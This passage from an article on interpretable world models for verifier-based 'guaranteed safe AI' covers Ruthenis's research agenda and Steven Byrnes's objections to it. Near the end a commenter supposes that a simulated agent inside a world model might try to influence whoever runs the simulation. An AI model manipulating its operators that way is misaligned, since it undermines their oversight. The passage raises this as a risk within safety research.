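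However, short code isn't always readable. LILO's compression algorithm found functions that had no obvious English name, and some of the smallest models that Rosas and colleagues studied need negative probabilities. Ruthenis expects some messiness like this and hopes to reduce it with practical adjustments. Ruthenis also argues that people can already read one advanced world model, their own, but concedes that parts of it may be accessible only to intuition. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how.

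Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

1. Learn an abstraction from data about its parts, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed.
2. Recognise an abstraction when it appears in different data, as when a newspaper's front page covers a different event each day. This still lacks a formal definition.
3. Divide raw data into samples that suit the first two steps. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas for this.

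Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project is three to five years. A commenter who has worked on program learning thought the project would require a revolution in that field, and asked what advantage Ruthenis had over its researchers or over Cyc. Ruthenis answered that big advances often come from using another field's tools, and offered to give more specific reasons in private.

### Byrnes's objections

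In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks the AI's plan before the AI can operate the valve, and the verifier needs an explicit world model to do this. Steven Byrnes has argued that a world model's data format has little to do with alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend. This is true of the format by itself, since a readable model of the valve and the village would be just as useful to an AI whose goal was to cause a flood.

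Byrnes also worries that research on explicit models could make AI more dangerous. In a comment on Ruthenis's agenda, Byrnes wrote that if it succeeded, it would lead somewhere close to reverse-engineering the neocortex, which Byrnes often begs people not to do. Another commenter warned that a better world model could become part of an AI trained by reinforcement learning to pursue goals, as happened with the transformer, which researchers first used to model language.

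Ruthenis agreed that a powerful enough compression algorithm would have dangerous uses, and proposed sharing such work only with trusted people who understand the risk. The commenter replied that AI researchers have a bad record at this, and that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have said something similar when they started. Secrecy may be possible for one researcher, but it would be much harder for a programme the size of Astera's.

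Byrnes also doubts that a good world model is possible without an agent. There are endless facts to learn, even about wrinkles in shirts, and he thinks only a system with goals can decide which ones are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could choose them through the training data. He added that people could combine the model's existing concepts when they needed a new one, much as anyone can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea beforehand.

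Another commenter objected that an accurate world model has to include people and other agents, and that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever runs the simulation. Choosing the training data might help here too, and Ruthenis suggested using only physics and biology. The commenter agreed that this would be less risky, but pointed out that agents arise from physics and biology too.

Both objections are much weaker against a model built for one job. Engineers who model a water tank already know which facts matter, and the model contains nobody who could influence them.
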